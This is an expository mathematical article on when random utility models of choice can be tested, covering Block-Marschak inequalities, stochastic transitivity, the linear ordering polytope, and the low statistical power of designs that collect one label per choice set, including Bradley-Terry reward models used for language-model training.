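# Testing random utility models when each choice set is observed only once

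## What does a random utility model claim, and about whose choices?

A random utility model is a mathematical description of choices that vary. One person offered options A and B ten times may choose A seven times and B three times, and ten people offered the same options once each may split the same way. The model explains this variation by assuming that the chooser always takes the highest-ranked option available, but that the ranking varies with fixed probabilities. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, studied which patterns of choice a random ranking can produce, and random utility models have since become standard tools in economics, psychology and marketing. Artificial intelligence developers also use a special case, the Bradley-Terry model, to turn people's comparisons of chatbot answers into scores for training a language model.

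### One distribution over orders

A choice set is the collection of options shown to a chooser on one occasion. The choice probability P_A(x) is the probability that the chooser takes option x from choice set A; for a pair of options a and b, P(a over b) is the probability that the chooser takes a. *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, by McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues, defines a random utility model as one that assigns each option a random number, called its utility, rules out ties, and has the chooser take the option with the highest utility. Only the order of the utilities affects the choice, so the model can also be described as drawing a random order of the options. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) credits Block and Marschak with proving that the two descriptions are equivalent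 for pairs. A random utility model is therefore a single probability distribution over strict preference orders that generates the choices from every choice set.

Three options can be strictly ordered in six ways. The shares below are invented, and the last four columns show which option a chooser with each order takes.

| Order, best first | Share | {a, b} | {b, c} | {a, c} | {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
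| abc | 30% | a | b | a | a |
| acb | 10% | a | c | a | a |
| bac | 20% | b | b | a | b |
| bca | 10% | b | b | c | b |
| cab | 10% | a | c | c | c |
| cba | 20% | b | c | c | c |

The probability of a choice is the sum of the shares of the orders that lead to it. Orders abc, acb and cab put a above b, so P(a over b) is 50%. Only abc and acb put a first, so the probability of choosing a from the full set is 40%.

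The definition is demanding because the same column of shares must account for choices from all four choice sets. McCausland and colleagues therefore describe random utility as a consistency principle. With three options, one can also calculate the shares from the choice probabilities. The share of order abc equals the probability of choosing b from {b, c} minus the probability of choosing b from {a, b, c}, here 60% minus 30%, because b gains exactly those choosers when a is removed. A share cannot be negative, so b's probability cannot be higher in the larger set; the Block-Marschak inequalities extend this reasoning to every order and choice set. With four or more options, different distributions of orders can produce identical choice probabilities, in which case knowing those probabilities exactly would not reveal how common each order is.

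### One changeable person, or many settled ones

Suppose three kinds of rater are equally common. The first ranks the options abc from best to worst, the second bca, and the third cab. Two thirds of raters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. If a rater is picked at random for each question, each of these preferences appears with probability 2/3. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each rater is consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox.

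In the population reading of a random utility model, preferences differ between people, each person's preference stays fixed, and the randomness comes from sampling people. Economists often have this reading in mind. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) introduces the random utility model as the cornerstone for understanding a population's decisions, and the variant it develops assumes that each individual's preferences remain stable over time.

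The same shares can also describe one person's choices. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober describe a doctoral student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two of three places on campus. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre (a) over the library (b) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (c) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. The adviser always picks the place closest to where she has just taught, and she teaches next to a different one of the three on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Her order is therefore abc on one day, bca on another and cab on the third, and each choice follows that day's order even though the totals make her look irrational. This is the individual reading, in which one person's preference changes from one choice to the next according to fixed probabilities.

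On both readings, the probability of choosing an option is the sum of the shares of the orders that rank it first in the choice set. Both kinds of variation can also occur together. If raters are chosen at random and each rater's order varies with mood, the shares average over raters and moods. They still form one distribution over orders, provided that every choice set draws its raters from the same pool.

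The two readings require different data. On the population reading, many people have to face the same choice set, but once each is enough, because a settled rater who sees the same pair again will only repeat the earlier answer. On the individual reading, one person has to face the same choice set many times, and other people's answers don't help. In a lottery experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues, for example, each of 30 participants chose 20 times from each of ten pairs, for a total of 200 choices per person. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed these data in *Commentary: “Neural signatures of intransitive preferences”*. Because people remember what they answered, Regenwetter and colleagues recommend that experimenters separate the repeats with decoys, unrelated choices that make it more plausible to treat the answers as independent. The person's underlying process must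 also not drift during the session.

The pattern of a rater's answers depends on how often their preference changes. Suppose we ask one rater about all three pairs, with preferences drawn from the three orders above. A rater who keeps one order throughout never produces a cyclic triad, in which a is chosen over b, b over c, and c over a, or the reverse. A rater who independently draws a new order before each question produces the first cycle with probability 8/27 and the reverse with probability 1/27, so the three answers are cyclic with probability 1/3. Yet every choice probability is the same in the two cases. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputes the assumption that people sample a new preference at every choice. If he is right, and an order persists through a run of questions, a person's answers to different pairs depend on one another, and a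 test that treats them as independent is poorly justified.

### Where Bradley-Terry fits

Most applied work uses a much smaller class of models, called independent-noise models. Each option has a fixed score, and at each comparison every option's score receives an independent random disturbance from the same distribution. The option with the higher total wins. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, write the probability that option i beats option j as F(w_i − w_j), where w_i and w_j are the scores and F is a known increasing function. Normally distributed noise gives the standard Thurstone model, which dates from the 1920s. Noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, gives the Bradley-Terry model, with F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

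Makur and Singh list fine-tuning language models as one use of this class. Here the options are alternative answers to a prompt, and a network called a reward model gives each answer a numerical score. Developers adjust the network until F, applied to the difference between two scores, matches the raters' picks as closely as possible.

Every independent-noise model is a random utility model, because each draw of the noise puts the options in some order, but it is a very particular kind. Suppose a beats b and b beats c, each with probability 2/3, or odds of two to one. Under Bradley-Terry, which is an independent-noise model, the odds multiply, so a must beat c at four to one, or 80% of the time. These probabilities come from a full set of shares for the six orders, from about 38% for abc down to about 5% for cba. Random utility in general only requires that P(a over c) be at least 1/3. If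 c ranks above a, then either b ranks above a or c ranks above b. Each of those happens in a third of the draws, so c can outrank a in at most two thirds. The three-rater example is exactly at this limit.

Regenwetter and colleagues note that econometricians mostly use "random utility model" to mean a fixed utility plus noise of some specified form, and remark that this is a bit odd when the utilities themselves are not random. A reported test of random utility may therefore be a test of something far narrower.

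### What stochastic transitivity adds

A preference order is transitive if anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Stochastic transitivity applies this idea to choice probabilities. *CurmElo*, a paper on rankings from forced choices, lists weak, moderate and strong forms. Suppose that P(a over b) and P(b over c) are both at least 1/2. Then the weak form requires P(a over c) to be at least 1/2, the moderate form requires it to be at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, and the strong form requires it to be at least the larger.

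Independent-noise models satisfy all three. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) prove the weak form in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*. The difference between two independent disturbances from the same distribution is symmetric around zero, so the option with the higher score wins more than half the time, and the majorities follow the scores. For the strong form, the gap in score between a and c is the sum of the gaps from a to b and from b to c. Neither of these is negative, so the gap from a to c is at least as large as either. Since F increases with the gap, a beats c at least as often as a beats b or b beats c.

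Random utility implies none of the three forms. In the three-rater example, P(a over b) and P(b over c) are both 2/3 but P(a over c) is 1/3, which violates the weak form and therefore the two stricter ones. A violation doesn't require correlated tastes. Makhijani and Ugander give the example of Efron's dice, four dice with unusual faces, each of which beats the next with probability 2/3, with the last beating the first. If the number rolled is the utility, the four utilities are independent, but their distributions differ in shape, which is enough to produce a cycle.

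Weak stochastic transitivity does not imply random utility either. Suppose the doctoral student's colleague has an adviser who picks a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time and a over c 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. Under random utility, b would outrank a in 10% of his states of mind, and c would outrank b in 10%. Since c can outrank a only when at least one of these holds, it could do so in at most 20%. But he picks c over a 30% of the time, so no distribution over orders produces his choices.

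Brown and colleagues trace the mismatch to two ideas about where variation comes from. In random utility models, preferences vary and responses are free of error. Weak stochastic transitivity fits a person who has one fixed preference order but makes mistakes, at most half the time on any pair. Their reanalysis found support for each idea in different participants. For one participant, the data favoured weak stochastic transitivity over an unrestricted model by a factor of about 3.5 and counted against random utility by a factor of about 100. For another, they favoured random utility by a factor of about 3.3 and counted against weak stochastic transitivity by about the same factor. These are single participants, and 3.3 is only just above the paper's threshold for strong evidence.

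Language models show a similar split. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of vignettes for each model. Of the 60 resulting tables of choice probabilities, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and only 13 satisfied random utility, so at least 23 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity but not random utility.

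If raters' choices contradict Bradley-Terry or violate strong stochastic transitivity, random utility may still be true of them. McCausland and colleagues discuss a model in which people try to avoid regret over the options they pass up. That model had fitted some data much better than a logit model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry. They argue that this is not evidence against random utility, because the logit model is a restrictive random utility model and the regret model is itself compatible with random utility for some parameter values. In a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, some participants' majority choices among gambles ran in cycles, and Tversky concluded that individuals could have intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues do not accept that inference, for the reason illustrated by the adviser's travels round the campus.

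A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the three-rater population, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, gives all three answers the same score by symmetry. It therefore predicts a probability of 1/2 for every pair, when the true figure is 2/3. The model is wrong about these raters, but this doesn't mean that any of them is confused, and collecting cleaner labels would not remove the cycle.

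### A probability and a single choice

Every condition so far concerns choice probabilities, but a rater who clicks on an answer supplies only the outcome of one comparison. In Makur and Singh's notation, the outcome is a variable that equals 1 if the first option wins and 0 if it loses, and the choice probability is the chance of a 1. The estimate of that probability is the number of times the first option wins divided by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons and a true probability of 2/3, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, which is already rough for testing whether a sum of three such probabilities exceeds a limit. With one comparison, the estimate is either 0 or 1, whatever the true probability is.

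Language models are a partial exception when they act as the raters. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, point out that researchers need repeated trials to estimate a human subject's choice probabilities, but can read a language model's directly from the probability that its first output token names one option or the other. Wasson and colleagues used the same method. But the probability applies only to the exact prompt used. When they reversed the order in which the two violations appeared, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 cases. A human rater provides only a click, and a click on a is compatible with every value of P(a over b) above zero.

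## Which restrictions on choice probabilities can be tested?

Even if every question were repeated often enough to make the choice probabilities exact, whether they could contradict random utility would depend on which choice sets they cover. A complete list of the conditions that random utility imposes has existed since 1978 for data on every choice set, but for data on pairs alone, mathematicians have complete lists only for small numbers of options. Some collections of pairs can never contradict random utility, because a random utility model fits them whatever their probabilities are.

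### The Block-Marschak inequalities

Let T be the full collection of options, A a choice set taken from it, and x an option in A. Block and Marschak's expression is

K_A(x) = Σ (−1)^|B∖A| P_B(x), summed over every set B with A ⊆ B ⊆ T.

Here |B∖A| is the number of options in B but not in A. The sum starts with x's probability in A, subtracts its probability in each set with one extra option, adds its probability in each set with two extra options, and so on. If T is {a, b, c, d} and A is {a, b}, then K_A(a) is P(a over b) minus a's probabilities in {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, plus its probability in T.

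Under random utility, this alternating sum equals the probability that x beats everything else in A and loses to everything outside A. To see why, take a single preference order and let W be the set containing x and all the options ranked below it. Someone with that order picks x from B exactly when B lies inside W, so the order adds 1 or −1 to the sum for every B that contains A and lies inside W. If W is A, the only such B is A itself, and the total is 1. If W contains A and other options, half of these sets B have an even number of options outside A and half have an odd number, so the total is 0. If W doesn't contain all of A, there is no such B, and the total is again 0. The sum is therefore the combined share of the orders in which x beats exactly the other members of A, which is the probability stated above.

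A probability cannot be negative, so K_A(x) ≥ 0 for every A and every x in A. These are the Block-Marschak inequalities. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, count n × 2^(n−1) of them for n options, or 12 for three options and 80 for five.

So far this shows only that random utility implies the inequalities. Falmagne proved the converse in 1978: if all the inequalities hold, some distribution over orders generates the choice probabilities. *Dynamic Random Choice* (2021) also credits Barberá and Pattanaik (1986) with this half of the result. Fiorini's 2004 proof, which uses a network, is the easiest to picture. Kono, Saito and Sandroni explain the idea behind it in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023). Each order is a route through a network of sets, starting at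 the empty set and adding the options one at a time, worst first, until all are included. A route completes the set A by adding x when x beats the rest of A and loses to everything outside A, so the share of routes taking that step is K_A(x).

We can also run the argument backwards, starting from choice probabilities without assuming that a model generated them. Because the probabilities in each choice set add up to 1, the K values on the steps into any intermediate set have the same total as those on the steps out of it, and the K values on the steps out of the empty set total 1. If none of the values is negative, we can walk through the network at random, choosing among the steps out of each set in proportion to their K values. Each walk produces an order of the alternatives. A walk takes each step with probability K_A(x), and P_A(x) is the sum of K_B(x) over all sets B that contain A,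 so the walks reproduce all the original choice probabilities.

This result applies to choosing a single best option. Some surveys ask for both the best and the worst option in each set. For such surveys, *A technical note on finite best-worst random utility model representations* (Colonius, 2024) reports a proof by Doignon that the analogous inequalities are not sufficient when a set has four or more options.

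### Three options

With T = {a, b, c}, three of the 12 inequalities require only that P_T(a), P_T(b) and P_T(c) are not negative, which is true of any probability. Six more come from the pairs. For x = a and A = {a, b}, the inequality is P(a over b) − P_T(a) ≥ 0, and the other five have the same form. The last three come from sets with a single option, which the chooser takes with probability 1. For A = {a}, the inequality is

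1 − P(a over b) − P(a over c) + P_T(a) ≥ 0.

The left side equals [P(b over a) − P_T(b)] + [P(c over a) − P_T(c)], the sum of two of the pair expressions, so it is nonnegative whenever they both are. The only remaining restriction is regularity, the condition that adding an option to a choice set never raises the probability of choosing an option already there.

The table applies this to two invented cases, with probabilities in percentages. In both, P(a over b) is 50, P(a over c) is 90 and P(b over c) is 70. The cases differ only in the choice probabilities for the full set.

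| Difference | Order it measures, best first | P_T(a), P_T(b), P_T(c) = 46, 48, 6 | P_T(a), P_T(b), P_T(c) = 60, 35, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(b over c) − P_T(b) | abc | 70 − 48 = 22 | 70 − 35 = 35 |
| P(c over b) − P_T(c) | acb | 30 − 6 = 24 | 30 − 5 = 25 |
| P(a over c) − P_T(a) | bac | 90 − 46 = 44 | 90 − 60 = 30 |
| P(c over a) − P_T(c) | bca | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| P(a over b) − P_T(a) | cab | 50 − 46 = 4 | 50 − 60 = −10 |
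| P(b over a) − P_T(b) | cba | 50 − 48 = 2 | 50 − 35 = 15 |

Both columns of differences add up to 100. In the first case, the differences are a valid set of shares and reproduce all the choice probabilities. In the second, −10% of choosers would have to hold the order cab, so no random utility model fits. The second case has the form of the asymmetric dominance effect, in which a decoy raises the probability of choosing the option that dominates it. McCausland and colleagues describe the set-up as a target (here a), a competitor (b), and a decoy (c) that is worse than the target but not worse than the competitor. An experimenter who asked only about pairs would have missed the problem, because the pair probabilities are the same in both cases.

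With four options, regularity is no longer enough to guarantee random utility. Suppose that people choose a over b 50% of the time, that adding either c or d alone lowers a's share to 40%, and that adding both lowers it to 20%. These shares satisfy regularity because no addition raises a's share, and one can choose the remaining probabilities so that regularity holds everywhere. Under random utility, however, c and d would each replace a in 10% of draws. Together they could lower a's share by at most 20 percentage points, but here they lower it by 30. The Block-Marschak expression for a in {a, b} is therefore negative, at 50 − 40 − 40 + 20 = −10.

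### Why the inequalities need every choice set

The Block-Marschak expression for a pair involves the pair itself and every larger set that contains it. With five options, one such inequality uses eight choice sets, and the full list of inequalities uses all 26 sets of two or more options. With ten options there are 1,013 such sets. An experimenter cannot safely leave any of them out. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, point out that if a full system of choice probabilities satisfies the inequalities, changing the probabilities in any one choice set of two or more options can always produce a violation. In the table above, for example, the two cases differ only in the probabilities for the full set.

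The same paper notes that because the inequalities are linear, if every person in a population satisfies them, then so do the population's choice probabilities, which are averages of the individual ones. If every choice set draws on the same mixture of people, a violation in the population therefore means that at least one person violates random utility. Stochastic transitivity, by contrast, can hold for every person and still fail for the population, as the Condorcet profile shows.

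### Pairs only

Many datasets contain nothing but pairs, and then none of the differences in the table is available. Some restrictions survive. Take three options and consider the statements "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a". No order makes all three true, because that would be a cycle, and no order makes all three false, because that would be the reverse cycle. Every order therefore makes either one or two of them true. The sum of the three choice probabilities is the average number of true statements, so

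1 ≤ P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2.

This is the triangle inequality. For the doctoral student's colleague in the previous section, whose choices fit no distribution over orders, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. The Condorcet profile has a sum of exactly 2.

Regularity also implies the triangle inequality. Under regularity, P_T(a) is at most P(a over b), P_T(b) is at most P(b over c), and P_T(c) is at most P(c over a). The three P_T values add up to 1, so the three pair probabilities add up to at least 1. The same argument applied to the reversed pairs shows that the sum is at most 2. Luce and Suppes showed in 1965 that the triangle inequality does not imply regularity and that regularity does not imply random utility.

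The argument about true statements works for a cycle of any length. If k options are arranged in a circle and each is compared with the next, every order makes at least one and at most k − 1 of the k statements true, so the probabilities must sum to between 1 and k − 1. When every pair has a known probability, the triangle inequalities already imply the inequalities for longer cycles. With four options, for example, the triangle inequalities for a, b, c and for a, c, d limit each sum to 2, so the two sums total at most 4. Since P(c over a) and P(a over c) sum to 1, the other four probabilities sum to at most 3. But if nobody has compared a with c or b with d, no triangle inequality can be tested, and the four-option inequality is the only restriction left.

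The restriction on cycles is weak. To violate the upper limit, the probabilities around a cycle must average more than 2/3 for three options, 3/4 for four and 4/5 for five. If each probability were a random number between 0 and 1, a third of triples would violate the triangle inequality in one direction or the other, but only one in 12 four-option cycles and one in 60 five-option cycles would violate the corresponding inequalities.

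### The linear ordering polytope

In principle, we can find all the restrictions on pair probabilities geometrically. With three options there are three pair probabilities, which we can plot as a point in a cube. A chooser with a fixed order has probabilities of 0 or 1, and so is at a corner. Six of the cube's eight corners correspond to the six orders, and the other two to the two cycles. Random utility allows any mixture of orders, so the points it permits form the solid whose corners are the six orders. This solid is the cube with its two cyclic corners cut off, and each cut corresponds to one half of the triangle inequality.

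For n options, the same construction gives the linear ordering polytope, a solid in n(n − 1)/2 dimensions. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) state in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* that a collection of pair probabilities fits a distribution over orders if and only if it lies inside this polytope. Each flat face, or facet, corresponds to one inequality that the test must include.

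The triangle inequalities, together with the requirement that each probability lies between 0 and 1, describe the whole polytope when there are at most five options, but not when there are six or more. Doignon and Rexhep (2015), in *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes*, credit this theorem to Dridi (1980). They also collect the facet counts in the table below. The middle column adds two limits for each pair of options and two for each triple.

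| Options | Limits on pairs and triples | Facets of the polytope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 70 | 910 |
| 7 | 112 | 87,472 |
| 8 | 168 | at least 488,602,996 |

With six options, choice probabilities can satisfy every triangle inequality and still fit no random utility model. Take options a1, a2, a3 and b1, b2, b3. Each a beats the b with the same number half the time and never beats the other two b's. All the remaining pairs split evenly. Every triangle inequality holds, some with equality. Now suppose that in some draw a1 beats b1 and a2 beats b2. Since a1 never beats b2 and a2 never beats b1, the order would have to run a1, b1, a2, b2 and back to a1, which is impossible. The same is true of any two of the three matching pairs, so at most one of "a1 beats b1", "a2 beats b2" and "a3 beats b3" can happen in any draw. Their probabilities therefore cannot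 add up to more than 1, but here they add up to 1.5. This violates what Doignon and Rexhep call the 3-fence inequality. They credit its discovery to two groups working independently. One of them, Cohen and Falmagne, wrote it up in 1978 as a counterexample to a conjecture of Marschak's.

A dataset on six or more options can therefore pass every triangle test and still contradict random utility. Failing any triangle test does rule out random utility, because the triangle inequality is necessary for any number of options.

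### Testing without a complete list

There is little prospect of a complete list of inequalities for pairs. Kono and colleagues say that finding one without redundancies has been an open problem since the 1980s, despite efforts in mathematics, psychology and economics. Chang and colleagues prove that even deciding whether given probabilities fit random utility is NP-hard when the choice sets can be any collection. Their proof uses data that cover all pairs. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of options.

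However, a test doesn't need the list. Kitamura and Stoye (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, work from the corners of the solid instead of its faces. They list the choices that each type of rational chooser would make, then test whether some mixture of the types reproduces the observed shares. They apply the method to consumer spending but suggest it for the linear ordering polytope as well. The difficulty is the number of types, since eight options have 40,320 orders and 13 have more than six billion.

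Another approach is to fill in the missing choice sets. Chang and colleagues explain that probabilities for an incomplete collection fit random utility exactly when one can assign probabilities to the missing sets so that the complete system satisfies every Block-Marschak inequality. For the pair probabilities in the earlier table (50%, 90% and 70%), regularity limits a to at most 50% of the choices from the full set, b to 50% and c to 10%. These limits add up to 110%, so valid probabilities for the full set exist, and a's share must be between 40% and 50%. For the Condorcet profile, the limits are 1/3 each and add up to exactly 1. Random utility then allows only an even three-way split, and any other probabilities for the full set would refute it.

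Filling in also keeps the problem smaller than the table of facets suggests. For eight options, the network of sets described earlier has 1,024 steps, while there are at least 488 million facets. Using such networks, Chang and colleagues cut the time for a test on one 25-option dataset from 57 hours to about 25 minutes. On a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of graphics memory, their methods can handle up to 24 options when the data cover many choice sets, and up to 35 when the data cover few.

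Kono and colleagues find a complete list of testable restrictions for one kind of incomplete data, in which some options' choices are never recorded and, whenever the data cover a choice set, they also cover every larger one. For example, one can use ticket revenues to work out how many commuters take the bus or the train, but not how many walk or drive. The familiar inequalities still apply wherever the data allow one to calculate them, but they are no longer sufficient. The additional conditions compare sums of Block-Marschak expressions. For instance, commuters who prefer the train to the bus, and the bus to at least one of walking and driving, must also prefer the train to at least one of walking and driving. They therefore cannot outnumber the commuters who prefer the train both to the bus and to at least one of walking and driving. If bus and train shares are available for every combination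 of transport, one can calculate the sizes of both groups without knowing how many people walk or drive. Analysts often merge all the unrecorded options into a single "outside option", and Kono and colleagues show that doing so can miss the additional conditions.

Their theorem does not help with data on pairs alone, because such data leave out all larger sets. Like every result above, it also assumes that people's tastes are unrelated to the choice sets they face. If people who like trains move to towns with stations, the choices in those towns come from a different distribution of preferences. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) drops this assumption. It uses data on choices and on how often each choice set occurs to derive limits on what the whole population would choose, including from sets that never appear in the data.

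### When pairs cannot contradict random utility

All the restrictions on pairs so far involve options arranged in a cycle. The comparison graph has a point for each option and a single line between any two options that somebody has compared, even if that pair was compared more than once. If the graph contains no cycle, every set of pairwise probabilities fits some random utility model.

The proof constructs the model by tossing an independent coin for each line to decide which of its two options wins, with the given choice probability as the coin's bias. An arrow then runs from the winner to the loser. Since the lines form no cycle, the arrows cannot form one either. As *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (2026) notes, it is well known that any set of arrows without a cycle extends to a complete order. One such order comes from repeatedly removing an option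 that no remaining arrow points to and placing it next. With a fixed rule for choosing when several options qualify, each set of tosses leads to one order, so the tosses define a probability distribution over orders. For every pair a and b that somebody compared, a ranks above b exactly when a won their toss, which happens with probability P(a over b).

Pairwise data can test random utility only if the comparison graph has a cycle. If it does, some choice probabilities would contradict random utility. For a cycle of k options, it is enough for each option to be chosen over the next with a probability above (k − 1)/k.

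In the extreme case, no option appears in more than one pair. Even if 10,000 people judged each of 1,000 such pairs, making the estimated choice probabilities very precise, random utility would fit them perfectly whatever they were. It would also fit any data from comparing 100 options with a single reference option, because the graph of comparisons is a star, which has no cycle. Chang and colleagues use a small star, with options 1, 2 and 3 each compared only with option 4, to show that some parts of a chooser's ranking have no effect on the data. If a chooser ranks 1 and 2 above 4, the order of 1 and 2 doesn't affect any of the observed choices.

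Recording which person gave which answer doesn't help either. If the same people judge every pair in a graph without cycles, each person's answers form a set of arrows without a cycle, and so extend to an order. This is true however the answers to different pairs are related, so no pattern of answers, from any number of people, could be inconsistent.

A similar argument applies to larger choice sets. If no two sets share more than one option, and no chain of overlapping sets returns to its starting set, one can draw a winner from each set independently and always find an order of all the options that is consistent with those winners. Regularity restricts the choice probabilities for {a, b} and {a, b, c} only because these sets share two options.

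The much narrower Bradley-Terry model also cannot be tested on a graph without cycles. One can give one option in each connected group a score of 0 and work outwards along the lines, setting each difference in score to the logarithm of the observed odds. No line leads back to an option that already has a score, so the requirements cannot conflict, and the model reproduces every probability strictly between 0 and 1. A perfect fit to isolated pairs is therefore no evidence that the model is right.

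## What can one observation per choice set show?

Suppose now that the comparison graph contains cycles, so some choice probabilities would contradict random utility, but the researcher uses a single-label design, in which each choice set (here, a pair) receives one judgement from one rater. The size and power of a statistical test help describe what such data can show. The size is the highest probability of rejecting random utility when it is true, which researchers usually keep to 5%. The power is the probability of rejecting random utility when it is false.

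The calculations below assume independent choices, which is reasonable when a different, randomly chosen rater labels each pair. If one rater labels every pair, a single cycle refutes the idea that this person keeps one order and makes no mistakes, but it doesn't refute random utility.

### One cycle and one reversal

Suppose three raters label one pair each, and they choose a over b, b over c, and c over a. If these choices have probabilities p, q and r, the probability of seeing all three is pqr. Random utility requires p + q + r to be at most 2 (the triangle inequality). For a given sum, the product is largest when the three probabilities are equal, so the cycle can have a probability of up to (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%. The Condorcet profile reaches this limit. A researcher who rejects random utility after seeing this cycle could therefore be wrong about 30% of the time when random utility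 holds, six times the usual 5%. Rejecting after a cycle in either direction raises the maximum error rate to 1/3.

Since a cycle can appear a third of the time under random utility, the researcher could bring the test's size down to 5% by rejecting random utility after only 15% of cycles, chosen at random. But then the test would reject random utility only 15% of the time even if everyone in the population always followed the same cycle.

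A violation of regularity is no easier to establish. Suppose one rater chooses x from {x, y, z} and another chooses y from {x, y}, as if adding z had made x more attractive. Let u be the probability of choosing x from {x, y, z} and v the probability of choosing x from {x, y}. The probability of observing both choices is u(1 − v). Regularity requires u to be at most v, so this probability is at most u(1 − u), which has a maximum of 1/4 when u is 1/2. A population in which half the people rank the options xyz and the other half yxz reaches this maximum. So neither the cycle nor this reversal can justify rejecting random utility at the 5% level.

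### The cycle as Bayesian evidence

For a Bayesian, the Bayes factor measures how much the cycle should change one's opinion. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Here the first hypothesis is that the choice probabilities satisfy the triangle inequality, which is all that random utility requires when there are three options and only pairs are offered. The second places no restriction on the choice probabilities.

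If p, q and r are unrestricted, and each is independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average probability of the cycle is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

Under the triangle inequality, the same uniform prior covers only the part of the cube where p + q + r lies between 1 and 2. Each of the two missing corners has volume 1/6, so the remaining volume is 2/3. To find the average of pqr over this part, we subtract what the corners contribute to the total of 1/8:

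- In the corner where the sum exceeds 2, write p = 1 − x, q = 1 − y and r = 1 − z. The integral of (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z) over x + y + z ≤ 1 is 1/6 − 3/24 + 3/120 − 1/720 = 47/720.
- In the corner where the sum is below 1, the integral of pqr is 1/720.
- The remainder is 1/8 − 48/720 = 7/120. Dividing by the volume of 2/3 gives an average of 7/80.

The Bayes factor after a cycle is therefore (7/80) ÷ (1/8) = 0.7. The two cycles together have probability 14/80 under the triangle inequality, which leaves 66/80 for the six transitive patterns. By symmetry, each transitive pattern has probability 11/80, so the Bayes factor after one is (11/80) ÷ (1/8) = 1.1.

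Someone who initially gave the triangle inequality a 50% probability would lower it to 41% after a cycle and raise it to 52% after a transitive pattern. This comparison can never strongly support the triangle inequality, because the inequality holds in two thirds of the cube. Even exact knowledge of three probabilities that satisfy it would give a Bayes factor of only 1.5. Exact knowledge of a violation would give a factor of 0, but the factor from a single cycle is far from 0.

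### Coin flips and fixed winners

A general argument shows that no test can be relied on to detect violations of random utility from single labels, however many pairs there are. This limit applies to larger examples as well as the small ones above. Ten options have 45 pairs and 120 triples, but counting cycles among them is still not a reliable way to detect violations.

If a population chooses each option in any pair of the ten options with probability 1/2, random utility is true of it, because a distribution that gives equal shares to all 3,628,800 orders produces these probabilities.

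In another hypothetical population, every pair has a fixed winner that everybody chooses. We select each winner beforehand by tossing a fair coin. All the probabilities are then 0 or 1, so random utility holds only if the winners fit a single order. Of the 2⁴⁵ possible patterns of winners (about 35 trillion), only 3,628,800 fit a single order, or one in 9.7 million. Every other pattern contains a cyclic triad whose three probabilities sum to 3, which is the maximum possible and exceeds the limit of 2.

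With one label per pair, these two procedures produce data with the same distribution. Each label is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, whether the coin is flipped before the rater arrives or while the rater is choosing.

This identity limits the power of every test. For each pattern of 45 labels, a test has some probability of rejecting random utility, usually 0 or 1. If raters flip coins, all patterns are equally likely, so the probability of rejection is the average of these probabilities over all patterns. For a test of size 5%, that average is at most 5%. If the winners are fixed, the labels always match the pattern of winners, so the test's power against that pattern is its probability of rejecting when it sees it. The test's average power over the patterns that violate random utility is therefore at most 5% divided by the proportion of patterns that violate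 it, and its power against at least one of them is no higher than this average.

| Options | Pairs | Patterns of winners | Patterns that fit an order | Highest power a 5% test can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 (75%) | at most 20% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 (37.5%) | at most 8% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 (11.7%) | at most 5.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 (2.2%) | at most 5.1% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 (0.00001%) | at most 5.0% |

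For three options, the earlier argument gives a tighter limit of 15%. For ten, the limit exceeds 5% only in the seventh decimal place. A researcher could guarantee 5% by ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in 20. Adding options brings the limit even closer to 5%, because a smaller share of patterns fits an order.

Looking only for gross violations doesn't help. A random pattern on ten options has 30 cyclic triads on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.7. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its average, at least 81% of patterns have 20 or more cyclic triads. Even against only those patterns, a 5% test cannot guarantee power above about 6.2%.

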